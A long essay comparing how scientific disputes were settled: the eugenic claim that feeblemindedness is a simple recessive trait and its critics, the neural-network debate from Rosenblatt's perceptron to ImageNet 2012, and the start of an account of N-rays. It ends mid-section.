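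Goddard's *The Kallikak Family* (1912) made the theory famous. It contrasted two lines of descent from one man, Martin Kallikak: a line full of misfortune, from a son he had in the 1770s with a supposedly feebleminded girl, and a respectable line, from the seven children he later had with his wife. Barker (1989), in *The Biology of Stupidity*, points out that the theory undermines this contrast. The girl's son was also supposedly feebleminded, so under the theory he must have received a defective copy from his father too, which makes Martin a carrier. Each of Martin's seven legitimate children then had an even chance of inheriting the defective copy. The chance that none of them did was (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128, so the respectable line would almost certainly have carried the same defect.

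Family charts could not separate heredity from upbringing either, because families share meals and trades as well as genes. Davenport published pedigrees that supposedly showed the inheritance of pellagra, a vitamin deficiency, and he explained families of naval officers by a gene for "thalassophilia", or love of the sea.

### The standing of the people behind it

These experts had excellent credentials. Davenport had taught at Harvard and the University of Chicago and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. The Harriman family first funded the Eugenics Record Office, and the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a leading funder of research, later took it over. In Britain, Reginald Punnett became professor of genetics at Cambridge in 1912. That year he told the First International Eugenics Congress in London that feeblemindedness strictly followed Mendel's rules. *Eugenics and the Genetics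 Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) notes that Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, welcomed the delegates.

These experts' agreement was less independent than it seemed. Edward East, a Harvard geneticist, cited Goddard for the claim that feeblemindedness was recessive. Punnett based his best-known calculation on East's figures, and the statistician R. A. Fisher answered Punnett using data from Goddard. By Goldman's arithmetic, experts who would have followed Goddard whether he was right or wrong added nothing to the evidence.

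Their standing nevertheless influenced lawmakers. Harry Laughlin, the superintendent of the Eugenics Record Office, testified to the House immigration committee as an expert on eugenics, and in 1924 Congress severely restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe. In *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed the state to forcibly sterilise people in institutions. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that three generations of imbeciles were enough, and Virginia sterilised a young woman named Carrie Buck. Aylward and colleagues write that testimony from geneticists helped secure the ruling.

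### A critique from fellow eugenicists

The first detailed critique appeared fourteen years before that ruling and came from people who wanted eugenics to succeed. David Heron worked at the Galton Laboratory in London under Karl Pearson, the leader of British academic eugenics. In 1913 he warned that careless American work threatened to place eugenics "entirely outside the pale of true science".

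Heron checked the American tables against one another, and the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* summarises what he found. Some people listed as having "died early" had also married and produced twelve children. Field workers were instructed to "make a special search" for relatives whom the theory required. Davenport had changed his definition of alcoholism as needed, counting it sometimes as normal and sometimes as a hidden or obvious defect.

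Heron's most damaging finding was that some couples had normal children even though both partners were supposedly feebleminded, which should have been impossible under the theory. There were 10 such exceptions in one set of 112 cases and 15 in another set of only 22. Wrong diagnoses or mistaken paternity might explain the 10, but they could hardly explain the 15 unless they were so common that the rest of the data was worthless too.

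Heron's paper had little effect in the United States. *The failure of a scientific critique* (Spencer and Paul, 1998) places it within the long and bitter feud between Mendelians and biometricians, who studied heredity by measuring how closely relatives resembled one another. Pearson's laboratory was on the biometric side, so Mendelians had an easy reason to discount the paper. Allen allows that suspicion of Mendel's theory may have influenced Heron, but Heron's main complaints did not depend on that suspicion, and a Mendelian could check whether the tables contradicted themselves. A year later William Bateson, the most prominent British Mendelian, still told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that marriages between two "defective" people "commonly produce no normal children at all".

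### Private doubts and public criticism

Thomas Hunt Morgan, whose work on fruit flies made him the leading American geneticist, had doubts early on but kept them largely private. In January 1915 he wrote to Davenport to complain of "reckless statements" and unreliable claims in the *Journal of Heredity*. He also resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association because he thought it was claiming more than it could justify. Allen writes that several other geneticists expressed their doubts only in letters, and that the little criticism published before 1925 appeared mostly in academic journals. Newspaper readers therefore had the impression that geneticists approved of eugenics.

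In 1916 the anthropologist Franz Boas objected publicly that eugenicists should first have established which traits people inherit, but had instead made "Nature not nurture" into a dogma. Others complained that nobody had defined "feeblemindedness". K. L. Kenrick, a British writer, argued in 1914 that the term was too vague to mean anything.

In 1924 Herbert Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins University, attacked the theory's genetics. Davenport's school assumed that each characteristic had its own gene. Jennings explained that many genes contribute to one characteristic, and that the same genes can produce very different results in different conditions. "The doctrine is dead," he wrote, adding that most well-informed geneticists had given it up ten to fifteen years earlier. In 1928 a New Zealand newspaper article, *Mental Deficiency*, repeated his verdict almost word for word and also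 cited Morgan. By then, an interested reader with no training could have learned that geneticists disagreed.

Morgan made his doubts public in 1925, in the second edition of *Evolution and Genetics*. He accepted that people inherit many physical malformations, but called it "extravagant" to claim that a single Mendelian factor caused feeblemindedness before anyone had established the condition's limits or how many physical defects might cause it. He noted that the notorious families in the pedigrees had lived in conditions that might have ruined an average family. He thought their troubles could be "communicated rather than inherited", and that social reform might deal with some of them sooner than selective breeding.

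The journalist Walter Lippmann made a similar point about intelligence tests. In 1923 Carl Brigham, a psychologist at Princeton, analysed the US Army's wartime tests and found that immigrants who had lived longer in the country scored higher. He concluded that the quality of immigrants had been falling for decades. Lippmann showed that scores followed years of schooling much more closely than years of residence. He knew this did not prove that schooling raised the scores, but he pointed out that the psychologists had not even made the comparison. Brigham and Goddard later withdrew their claims, but Davenport and Laughlin never did.

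In his history thesis *Simple Liars, Damned Liars, Davenport the Expert, and Scientific Critics of Eugenics* (2024), Thomas Matthew Morgan, a namesake of the geneticist, argues that Davenport understood scientific method as well as his critics did but set it aside when it suited his politics. Davenport's 1928 article on crime is consistent with this. He began by accepting that heredity and environment probably both play some part in every case, then discussed only heredity. If the thesis is right, an observer could not have told Davenport from his sounder critics by testing how well each understood science.

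### Laughlin's prison figures

Laughlin's evidence to Congress was easier for an outsider to check, because it consisted of simple arithmetic. In 1921 he asked prison superintendents across the country to list their inmates by nationality. He then divided each nationality's share of the prisoners by its share of the general population, so a group with its expected number of prisoners would score 1. Northern Europeans scored 1 or less, and southern and eastern Europeans scored well above 1. Laughlin presented this as a hereditary difference in the tendency to commit crime.

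In 1924 Joseph Gilman, who taught business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed out that the two halves of the calculation came from different years. The prison counts were from 1921, but the population shares were from the 1910 census. Many southern and eastern Europeans had arrived in between. Suppose a nationality grew from 2 per cent of the population in 1910 to 3 per cent in 1921 and supplied 3 per cent of the prisoners that year:

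- correct score: 3 ÷ 3 = 1
- Laughlin's score: 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5

The group would seem to have 50 per cent more prisoners than expected, although it had exactly its share.

Laughlin had noticed the mismatch and defended it. He said immigrants took time to end up in prison, so the 1920 census would have made them look better than they were. Some delay is plausible, but using the 1910 census amounted to assuming that nobody who had arrived since then was in prison.

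Gilman found other faults that pushed the scores the same way. State and federal prisons held about twelve times as many men as women, and most of the prisoners were young. Immigrant groups had a larger share of young men, who usually came ahead of their families. If men are twelve times as likely as women to be in prison, a group that is 70 per cent male will have about a third more prisoners per head than one that is half male, even if its men are no more criminal. Laughlin also compared the prisoners reported to him with the population of the whole country, although prisons in the north-east, where most European immigrants lived, had answered his questionnaire more often than prisons elsewhere.

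These objections required no knowledge of genetics. Gilman published them the same year Congress passed the immigration law, and they did not stop it. Jennings had sent the committee written evidence against Laughlin's claims, but that did not stop the law either.

### Punnett's 8,000 years

Even geneticists who accepted the recessive theory could ask how well sterilisation would work. Punnett did so in 1917, with help from the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. He assumed that no feebleminded person would have children and that everyone else would choose partners without regard to the gene.

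Let q be the proportion of all copies of the gene that are defective. A child is feebleminded only if both parents pass on a defective copy, which happens with probability q × q. If 3 people in 1,000 are feebleminded, q is the square root of 0.003, or about 0.055. When feebleminded people have no children, defective copies reach the next generation only through carriers, and the new proportion is:

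q₁ = q₀ ÷ (1 + q₀), which is the same as 1/q₁ = 1/q₀ + 1

Every generation of selection therefore adds exactly 1 to 1/q, so the number of generations needed to reach any later proportion qₙ is:

n = 1/qₙ − 1/q₀

To reduce the trait from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, q must fall to about 0.0032. This takes 316.2 − 18.3, or about 298 generations. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer and colleagues, 2021) quotes Punnett's estimate of "something over 250 generations, or about 8000 years". The exact answer makes his point slightly stronger.

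Progress is slow because most defective copies of the gene are in carriers, who seem normal. When 3 people in 1,000 are feebleminded, about 1 in 10 is a carrier, and sterilising every feebleminded person removes only 5.5 per cent of the defective copies. As the trait becomes rarer, carriers have a larger share of the copies. The table applies the formula to Punnett's figure and to a higher starting figure of 1 in 100.

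| Generations of complete selection | Cases per 100,000, starting from 3 in 1,000 | Cases per 100,000, starting from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 270 | 826 |
| 2 | 244 | 694 |
| 3 | 221 | 592 |
| 10 | 125 | 250 |
| 100 | 7 | 8 |
| 298 | 1 | 1 |

Opponents of sterilisation soon used Punnett's figure in pamphlets and at a British Medical Association debate in 1923. But Punnett was a committed eugenicist, and he concluded that the state would have to find the carriers and restrict their reproduction as well.

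### Fisher's reply

Fisher, who became one of the founders of modern statistics, was also an active member of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 1924 he used the same mathematics as Punnett to answer him, but calculated how far cases would fall in the first few generations rather than how many generations it would take for the trait to nearly disappear. If 1 person in 100 has the trait at the start, cases fall by 17.4 per cent in one generation and by more than 40 per cent in three. For a starting frequency of 3 in 1,000, Fisher wrote that cases would fall by "over 11 per cent" in the first generation, although the formula gives 10.1 per cent.

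Both men's arithmetic was essentially right, but they differed over what counted as success. A policy that has no hope of eliminating a trait can still reduce it noticeably within a lifetime. Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* claims that the mathematics showed sterilisation "would never appreciably reduce" the percentage of people affected. That is too strong, because on Punnett's own assumptions a tenth of the cases would disappear in the first generation.

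Fisher also rejected the assumption that people choose partners at random. He argued that feebleminded people usually had children with partners from the same poor neighbourhoods, many of whom were also feebleminded. Under this pattern of mating, a larger share of the defective copies of the gene is in people who show the trait rather than in hidden carriers, so sterilisation removes more copies in each generation. The reasoning is valid, but Fisher's evidence that people mated this way came from Goddard.

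Fisher was more careful than Punnett about the theory. He wrote that "no responsible authority" would claim that all feebleminded people were genetically alike, and he thought several genes were probably involved. But his main figure assumed a single recessive gene. The two geneticists argued about how fast selection would work, and a reader impressed by the precision of their argument could easily have missed how weak the evidence was for the theory they were using.

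The Eugenics Society printed thousands of copies of Fisher's article. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) describes how the Society's president asked Fisher for a further pamphlet, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", to impress doctors. In 1930 Fisher and his colleagues told *The Lancet* that sterilisation would cut mental defect by as much as 17 per cent in one generation "even on the most unfavourable" assumptions. That was untrue, since Punnett's lower starting figure gives only 10 per cent. A doctor in Bristol had already credited Fisher with predicting a fall of one-third, in *The Duty of Medicine to the Race* (1929).

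Doctors who worked in institutions doubted the 17 per cent. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold said that only about 5 per cent of the people certified as defective had a parent who was also certified, so sterilising those parents could prevent at most 5 per cent of cases. His figure is also lower than the recessive theory predicts. With random mating, the share of affected people who have at least one affected parent is 1 − (1 − q)², which is 19 per cent when the trait affects 1 person in 100 and 11 per cent when it affects 3 in 1,000. The comparison was a good reason to doubt the 17 per cent, but it isn't conclusive, because the law under which Britain certified people dated only from 1913, and many affected parents would never have come before the authorities.

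By October 1930 the campaigners were afraid to quote Fisher's number, and they left it out of their next pamphlet. Parliament rejected their sterilisation bill in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89. A government committee that included Fisher then dismissed Goddard's work as "unscientific" and said his field workers had found what he told them to find. The committee unanimously recommended voluntary sterilisation, but Parliament never acted on its report.

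### How the claim lost scientific support

In the United States, the Carnegie Institution began to doubt the eugenics research it funded. As early as 1923, its president, John Merriam, asked Morgan and other geneticists about Davenport's work, and they told him that most of it was second-rate or worse. Merriam later sent two committees to inspect the Eugenics Record Office. Allen dates the first visit to 1930 and gives both 1935 and 1937 for the second. The Eugenics Archive also gives 1935, which is probably correct.

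The second committee severely criticised the office for spending effort and money on "a futile system for indexing" records that almost nobody used. Field workers had recorded traits such as loyalty, sense of humour and "holding a grudge", which only close friends could have judged. Even records of eye colour were nearly worthless when made by untrained observers.

In 1936 a committee of the American Neurological Association, led by Abraham Myerson, published a review of eugenic sterilisation. The committee found that mental illnesses were not closely enough related to share a single inherited cause. It also judged much of the earlier research invalid, naming Davenport and the Cold Spring Harbor group. The Carnegie Institution closed the Eugenics Record Office on 31 December 1939. Davenport had retired and Laughlin was ill by then, so scientific criticism was not the only reason for the closure,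 though Allen thinks it must have played some part.

The critics had shown that the evidence for the recessive theory was bad, but the causes of mental disability were still unclear. Lionel Penrose, a British doctor who had studied psychoanalysis in Vienna, began investigating them in 1931 at an institution in Colchester. He examined 1,280 patients medically and investigated their families. In his survey, published in 1938, he reported many different causes, both genetic and environmental.

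Some of these causes were recessive, including phenylketonuria, a rare metabolic disorder that can cause severe mental disability, although Penrose found that environment affects it too. Davenport and Goddard had treated many different conditions as one and given all of them an explanation that was right for only a few.

Penrose also undermined Punnett's plan to restrict carriers. In his inaugural lecture at University College London, Penrose (1946) estimated that about two people in three carry at least one serious recessive defect. Preventing every carrier from having children would therefore mean preventing most of the population from having them.

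### Whether better genetics ended eugenics

The history of the recessive theory partly supports the common view that eugenics declined because geneticists learned how complicated heredity is. Jennings and Morgan used new genetics against the theory, and Penrose replaced it with a better one. But the faults Heron and Gilman found, contradictory tables and mismatched dates, would have been faults in any decade.

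Aylward and colleagues reject this view as an account of eugenics as a whole. They show that geneticists also used new knowledge to defend eugenics. Fisher made sterilisation look more promising by adding realistic detail about mating. Penrose later used statistical methods that Fisher had developed to argue the other side, that small improvements in people's surroundings could outweigh any effect of selection.

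Many geneticists who rejected the American research still wanted some form of eugenics. Bodmer and colleagues note that in 1939 twenty-three of them, including several of the movement's fiercest critics, signed a manifesto on how to improve the world's population genetically. Others preferred to stay out of politics. In 1934 a member of Britain's Genetical Society, with Nazi statements about Jewish "blood" in mind, proposed letting its committee comment publicly on claims about heredity in the press. The members voted it down ten to five.

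Aylward and colleagues are right about the movement, but the older view is more accurate on the claim about feeblemindedness. By the late 1930s few leading researchers on mental disability would have defended that claim, and the best explanation for this is its critics' evidence. The claim lasted longer among geneticists who did not work on the subject. A. F. Shull, a zoologist at the University of Michigan, still described feeblemindedness as recessive in a 1938 textbook, which also reproduced Laughlin's figures on immigrants.

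### Laws that outlasted the science

The scientific criticism had much less effect on the law. Jennings had pronounced the doctrine dead three years before *Buck v. Bell*, and American states kept passing new sterilisation laws until the Second World War. Germany adopted compulsory sterilisation in 1933. According to the Eugenics Archive, American programmes continued until their association with Nazi Germany discredited them, but Aylward and colleagues point out that sterilisation continued in the United States and Canada after 1945.

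One reason is that the laws did not depend entirely on the theory. Officials could argue that a woman in an institution would be a poor mother whatever the cause of her disability, or that her children would cost the state money. Once a legislature had set up a board to approve operations, it could keep approving them without anyone having to defend Goddard's pedigrees again.

The claim that feeblemindedness is a simple recessive trait is discredited, and 1938, the year of Penrose's survey, is a reasonable date for the acceptance of the view that replaced it. The change in practice is harder to date. American states were carrying out far fewer sterilizations by the 1960s, but the laws allowing them often lasted longer. Alberta repealed its 1928 law in 1972, and in 1974 Virginia repealed the law used against Carrie Buck. California had a sterilization law from 1909 to 1979. The Supreme Court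 has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

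## Neural networks, 1958 to 2012

Neural networks learn from examples. Their main rival was symbolic artificial intelligence (AI), in which programmers write facts and rules as symbols and the machine reasons with them. Most AI researchers gave up on networks in the 1960s, returned to them in the 1980s, lost interest again in the 1990s and adopted them for good after 2012. Heron and Gilman had attacked eugenics by finding faults in its data, whereas the critics of neural networks had a mathematical proof. The proof covered much less than most of the critics' colleagues supposed.

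### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, called his network the perceptron. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the first machine, the Mark I, was the size of a room and had a grid of 400 light sensors. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the rest of the design. The sensors fed 512 "association units", each wired to no more than 40 sensors, and the association units fed eight output units. Every connection to an output unit had a weight, a number that set how strongly one unit affected the other. An output unit added up the weights of the active association units and fired if the total exceeded a threshold.

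The machine learned by changing these weights. If an output unit failed to fire when it should have, the weights on its active connections went up, and if it fired wrongly they went down. Rosenblatt claimed that if any set of weights could do the task, this procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt and became a leader of symbolic AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not believe this at first, but the claim was correct.

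In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research presented the project, which it funded, to the press in Washington. The Mark I had not been built yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer. The simulation classified squares as being on the left or the right and was correct 97 times out of 100. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

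The demonstration was much more modest than the headlines. The perceptron treated two images as similar if they covered mostly the same sensors. If Rosenblatt had scattered squares and triangles of the same size across the grid, the perceptron could not have told them apart.

Rosenblatt complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". His technical work was more careful, and his 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, so Olazaran thinks historians make too much of his exaggerations. But the newspapers did not invent them all. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes the claim about conscious, self-reproducing machines to Rosenblatt himself, and in 1959 he wrote that the perceptron could have original ideas.

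The other side attracted similar publicity. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, though he denied saying it. Both approaches came with extravagant predictions, so a newspaper reader could not have used them to decide between the two.

### The proof about "exclusive or"

In 1969 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a study of what such machines could and could not compute. The simplest example is "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. A unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should fire only when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights on the inputs w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The unit fires if its weighted total is greater than t, so it must satisfy four conditions:

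1. Both inputs off, so it must not fire: 0 ≤ t
2. Only the first input on, so it must fire: w₁ > t
3. Only the second input on, so it must fire: w₂ > t
4. Both inputs on, so it must not fire: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2t. These contradict each other, so no weights can work. Rosenblatt's theorem was still true, but it guaranteed successful training only where suitable weights existed.

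Adding a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit has input weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives both inputs directly, with weights of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5. If only one input is on, the output unit's total is 1 and it fires. If both are on, its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it does not. Network researchers knew this years before the book appeared, but they lacked a reliable way for a machine with several layers of adjustable weights to find suitable values by itself.

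Minsky and Papert's theorems covered machines like the Mark I, in which only the last layer of weights could change. One theorem concerned parity, the problem of telling whether an odd number of sensors is active. With two sensors, this is the same as exclusive or. They proved that to compute parity, the machine would need at least one association unit wired to every sensor, however large the grid. This defeated the purpose of a machine meant to combine many small, local observations.

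Another theorem concerned whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose each association unit sees only a small patch, and take a figure so long that no unit sees both ends. Minsky and Papert drew four versions. The original is in two pieces, changing either end joins them, and changing both ends leaves two pieces again. If the original gives a total of s, and the changes to the left and right ends add a and b, the machine needs:

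s ≤ t, s + a > t, s + b > t, s + a + b ≤ t

Adding the middle two conditions and then the outer two produces the same contradiction as before. An ordinary computer program can solve both problems easily, by counting the active sensors or by tracing the figure from point to point.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, only one of which was connected, and it is almost impossible to tell which by looking. This was a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human sight, but it was less help to an engineer who wanted a working machine.

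### What the book conjectured and what readers took from it

Minsky and Papert wrote only briefly about machines with more layers. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over, and gave "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They did not claim to have proved this. They called the question an important research problem and allowed that somebody might find a powerful learning theorem for such machines.

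Block objected that perceptron researchers had always regarded the single-layer machine as only a first step. Bernard Widrow, whose group at Stanford had built its own networks, later said that the limits described in the book were "pretty much irrelevant" because his group was working with more sophisticated designs. But neither group had found a good way to train several layers. The conjecture was a reasonable guess in 1969, and the evidence for it was that capable people had tried to train such networks and failed.

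Many readers nevertheless treated the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that the book had shown "something much less than this" and had misleadingly suggested that single-layer machines were central to the field. He also admitted to some hostility and a wish to stop funding for applications he saw as misguided. He blamed the misreading on AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence, which led them to treat a limit on what a machine could do as a reason to dismiss it. He pointed out that more than half of the book described things perceptrons could do.

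In a later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the sweeping interpretation resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, which gained money and authority from that interpretation. The order of events partly supports him. A network group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funds in 1966 and moved to symbolic robotics. Widrow's group had already turned to antennas and telephone systems. The book could not have caused either decision, although Minsky had been making some of its arguments in public since the late 1950s.

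Symbolic AI also had an advantage in funding. An official at the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that in the 1960s the office could offer projects about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. That agency backed symbolic AI, and Rosenblatt never persuaded it to pay for the large machine he wanted. He died in a boating accident in 1971, at 43.

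The thesis goes further and says that nothing in Minsky and Papert's criticism was intrinsically compelling. That is true of their conjecture, which a funder could have rejected without making a logical error, but not of their theorems, which would have held regardless of who had the money. The difficulty of training several layers was also real, and Rosenblatt had acknowledged it himself.

### Backpropagation

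A few researchers kept working on networks during the 1970s, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Interest returned in the 1980s, when several groups independently found that a method called backpropagation could train hidden units. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known account in 1986.

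The difficulty had been working out which hidden connection to blame for a wrong answer. Threshold units made this harder, because a small change in a weight usually has no effect at all and then suddenly flips the output. Backpropagation replaces the threshold with a smooth curve, so that every small change in a weight changes the output slightly. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error, and then works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, to calculate how much each weight contributed. For a single chain of units, the calculation is:

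effect of a weight on the error = its effect on the hidden unit × the hidden unit's effect on the output × the output's effect on the error

When there are several chains, the computer adds their effects. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with more examples.

One network of this kind learned exclusive or after 2,232 repetitions. Papert asked whether people should be more impressed that it had learned or that it had learned so slowly, since a programmer would find the task trivial. That was a good question, but the result still counted against the 1969 conjecture, because a machine with a hidden layer had found the kind of solution that researchers previously had to work out by hand.

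Backpropagation did not come with the theorem that Minsky and Papert had asked for. It can settle on weights that no small change will improve, even when much better ones exist. It could still do much more than Rosenblatt's procedure, which had a guarantee but could do little.

### Digit readers and the second loss of interest

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train a neural network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes, and by the late 1990s a later version was reading millions of bank cheques a day. These were convolutional networks, which learn small detectors for features such as edges and apply each detector across the whole picture. A network that has learned to spot a stroke in one corner can therefore spot it in another, which dealt with a weakness that Rosenblatt had acknowledged in the perceptron. Reusing each detector also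 meant that the network had far fewer weights to learn.

Many researchers still moved to other methods in the 1990s, such as support vector machines. These also learn from examples, and they separate two categories by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. They recognized digits about as accurately as the neural networks of the time, and their training problem had a single best solution that a computer could reliably find.

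In 2000, neural networks worked on small, tidy images, needed expert handling and came with no guarantee. Networks with many layers, which should have been the most powerful, were very hard to train. Sceptics had reason to doubt them, but were wrong to conclude that training such networks from random starting weights would always be too difficult. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton blame the disappointing results on a lack of labelled examples and computing power.

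Specialists in computer vision also objected to neural networks because most of them believed that someone who understood the task had to design a vision system by hand. Not long before the field accepted neural networks, its leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used a neural network and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Better accuracy could not answer this objection, because it was about understanding.

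### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs that people recruited online labelled by hand. From 2010 its organisers ran an annual contest using about a thousand categories. The 2012 contest had about 1.2 million pictures for training and 100,000 for the test. A program could make five guesses about each test picture and was marked wrong if none was correct.

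The team that entered as SuperVision consisted of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto. Their convolutional network had eight layers of adjustable weights, 650,000 units and 60 million weights and other adjustable numbers. The other leading teams used features that people had designed, such as standard ways of summarising edges and colours, and trained a program only to sort pictures by those features. The official results from ImageNet (2012) give these error rates for each team's best entry, with both of the Toronto entries:

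| Team | Approach | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision, with extra training pictures | Neural network | 15.3% |
| SuperVision, with the supplied pictures only | Neural network | 16.4% |
| ISI (Tokyo) | Designed features | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Designed features | 27.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA | Designed features | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | Designed features | 29.6% |
| LEAR-XRCE | Designed features | 34.5% |

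In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the Toronto team's network had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, against 26.2 for the runner-up. The network's rate is usually given as 15.3 per cent, but the team used extra training pictures to reach that figure, so 16.4 is the fairer comparison. The gap of nearly 10 percentage points, or about 9,750 test pictures, is far too large for luck to explain. The next three teams were within one point of one another, so small refinements of the hand-designed features were unlikely to close it.

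The form of the 2012 contest made the result hard to dispute. The organisers kept the correct answers to the test pictures secret, so no team could adjust its program until it happened to do well on them. By entering, the rival teams had also accepted the task and the error rate as a fair test before they knew who would win. This made it hard for the losers to object that the task was the wrong one, as Block had objected to Minsky and Papert's choice of tasks in 1970.

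Other researchers could also try the method, because the winners released their code and the network ran on two graphics cards sold for computer games. KubeDojo's *The ImageNet Smash* reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, as did almost all the teams in 2014, when the winning error rate was down to 6.7 per cent. A reasonable acceptance date is therefore 2014, at least for computer vision. A single practice date is harder to give. Banks relied on networks to read cheques long before most vision researchers accepted them, but wide use in consumer products came only after 2012.

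### Whether the dispute could have ended sooner

Rosenblatt's supporters could not have run this test in 1969, or even in 1990. Until shortly before the contest, most sets of labelled pictures contained only tens of thousands of images. ImageNet needed the web for its photographs and a website where thousands of people labelled them for small payments. Training the network took five or six days on hardware far beyond what earlier researchers had.

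More money would probably not have changed this. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless in the 1960s because the means to build it properly did not exist. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *The Perceptron Controversy* makes a similar case about later decades, arguing that early computers saved money by reusing one small processor, whereas a network built in hardware would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon.

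New ideas mattered too, alongside data and computing power. The winning network used units that output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass the total on unchanged. Networks with these units trained several times faster than networks with the older smooth curves, and the team said it could not have experimented with such large networks without them. The network also used dropout, a recent technique that switches off a random half of the units in some layers during each round of training, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one unit. With these ideas, somebody might have produced a convincing result a few years earlier, but hardly decades earlier.

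### What is still in dispute

Advocates of neural networks were right that a machine can learn from examples to recognise things better than people can program it to. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes similarly spectacular results in automatic translation. Rosenblatt predicted in 1958 that later perceptrons would recognise faces and translate speech. Networks now do both, although they have many layers and took half a century to arrive, and Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons are still correct.

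The contest left open whether learning can replace symbols altogether. Researchers in 2026 still disagree about whether larger networks and more training will be enough for reliable reasoning, or whether machines also need explicit rules. Current systems do not settle the question, because many combine a network with symbolic tools such as calculators, search programs and proof checkers. Papert expected neither side to win outright, since he doubted that any single mechanism could account for every kind of thinking.

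The complaint that networks give no insight also persists. Anyone with a copy of the 2012 network can read all 60 million of its numbers, but reading them does not show, in ordinary terms, why it calls one picture a leopard and another a jaguar. Researchers can now identify what some parts of a network respond to, but they disagree about how much of its behaviour such findings explain. This disagreement matters to alignment researchers who want to know why a system acts as it does.

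## Two disputes settled quickly: N-rays and the stomach ulcer bacterium

Supporters of neural networks waited half a century for the data and computers needed to test their claim properly. Two other disputes ended much sooner because researchers already had the equipment and methods for the important tests. Most physicists took about eighteen months to reject N-rays, a supposed new form of radiation. Doctors took about twelve years to accept that a bacterium causes most ulcers of the stomach and duodenum, the first part of the intestine.

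### Blondlot's new kind of light

René Blondlot was a physics professor at Nancy, in eastern France, and had won two prizes from the French Academy of Sciences. Bloch (1986), in *René Blondlot et les rayons N*, describes him as a skilled experimenter. Early in 1903 Blondlot was testing whether X-rays are polarised, meaning that they vibrate in a preferred direction. If they were, a small electric spark in their path should glow more brightly in some positions than in others. He saw the spark brighten where he believed no X-rays could affect it, and in March he announced a new radiation, which he later named N-rays after Nancy.

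Physicists had good reason to take Blondlot seriously. They had discovered radio waves, X-rays and radioactivity in the previous fifteen years, so another invisible radiation was easy to believe in.

The weakness was in the method of detection. An observer sat in a dark room and judged by eye whether a faint spark or a spot of phosphorescent paint became slightly brighter. Blondlot used this method and reported that N-rays came from gas lamps, the Sun, tempered steel and bent canes, and that they passed through wood and aluminium but not water. Hines adds in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* that the few things said not to emit them included green wood and metal "anesthetized" with ether or chloroform.

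Confirmations came quickly. Augustin Charpentier, who taught medical physics at Nancy, reported N-rays from muscles, nerves and the working brain. Jean Becquerel, whose father had discovered radioactivity, also published in support. Bloch counts about a hundred other researchers and nearly 300 articles in three years. But they mostly relied on judging faint light by eye, as in the original experiments, and they knew what they were supposed to see. The Indiana physicists Ramsey and Haseman noted in *An Investigation of N-Rays* (1904) that until very recently every successful experimenter had been French.

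In February 1904 Blondlot announced a second kind of radiation, N₁-rays, which he said dimmed a phosphorescent screen. After that, an observer who saw the screen darken when it should have brightened could report N₁-rays instead of a failed experiment.

### Failed replications before the famous visit

Physicists had been failing to find N-rays for months before one American's visit, which popular accounts often credit with ending belief in them. In Berlin, Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer could not repeat Blondlot's results. In November 1903 Lummer told the German Physical Society that he could imitate many of the effects without any source of rays.

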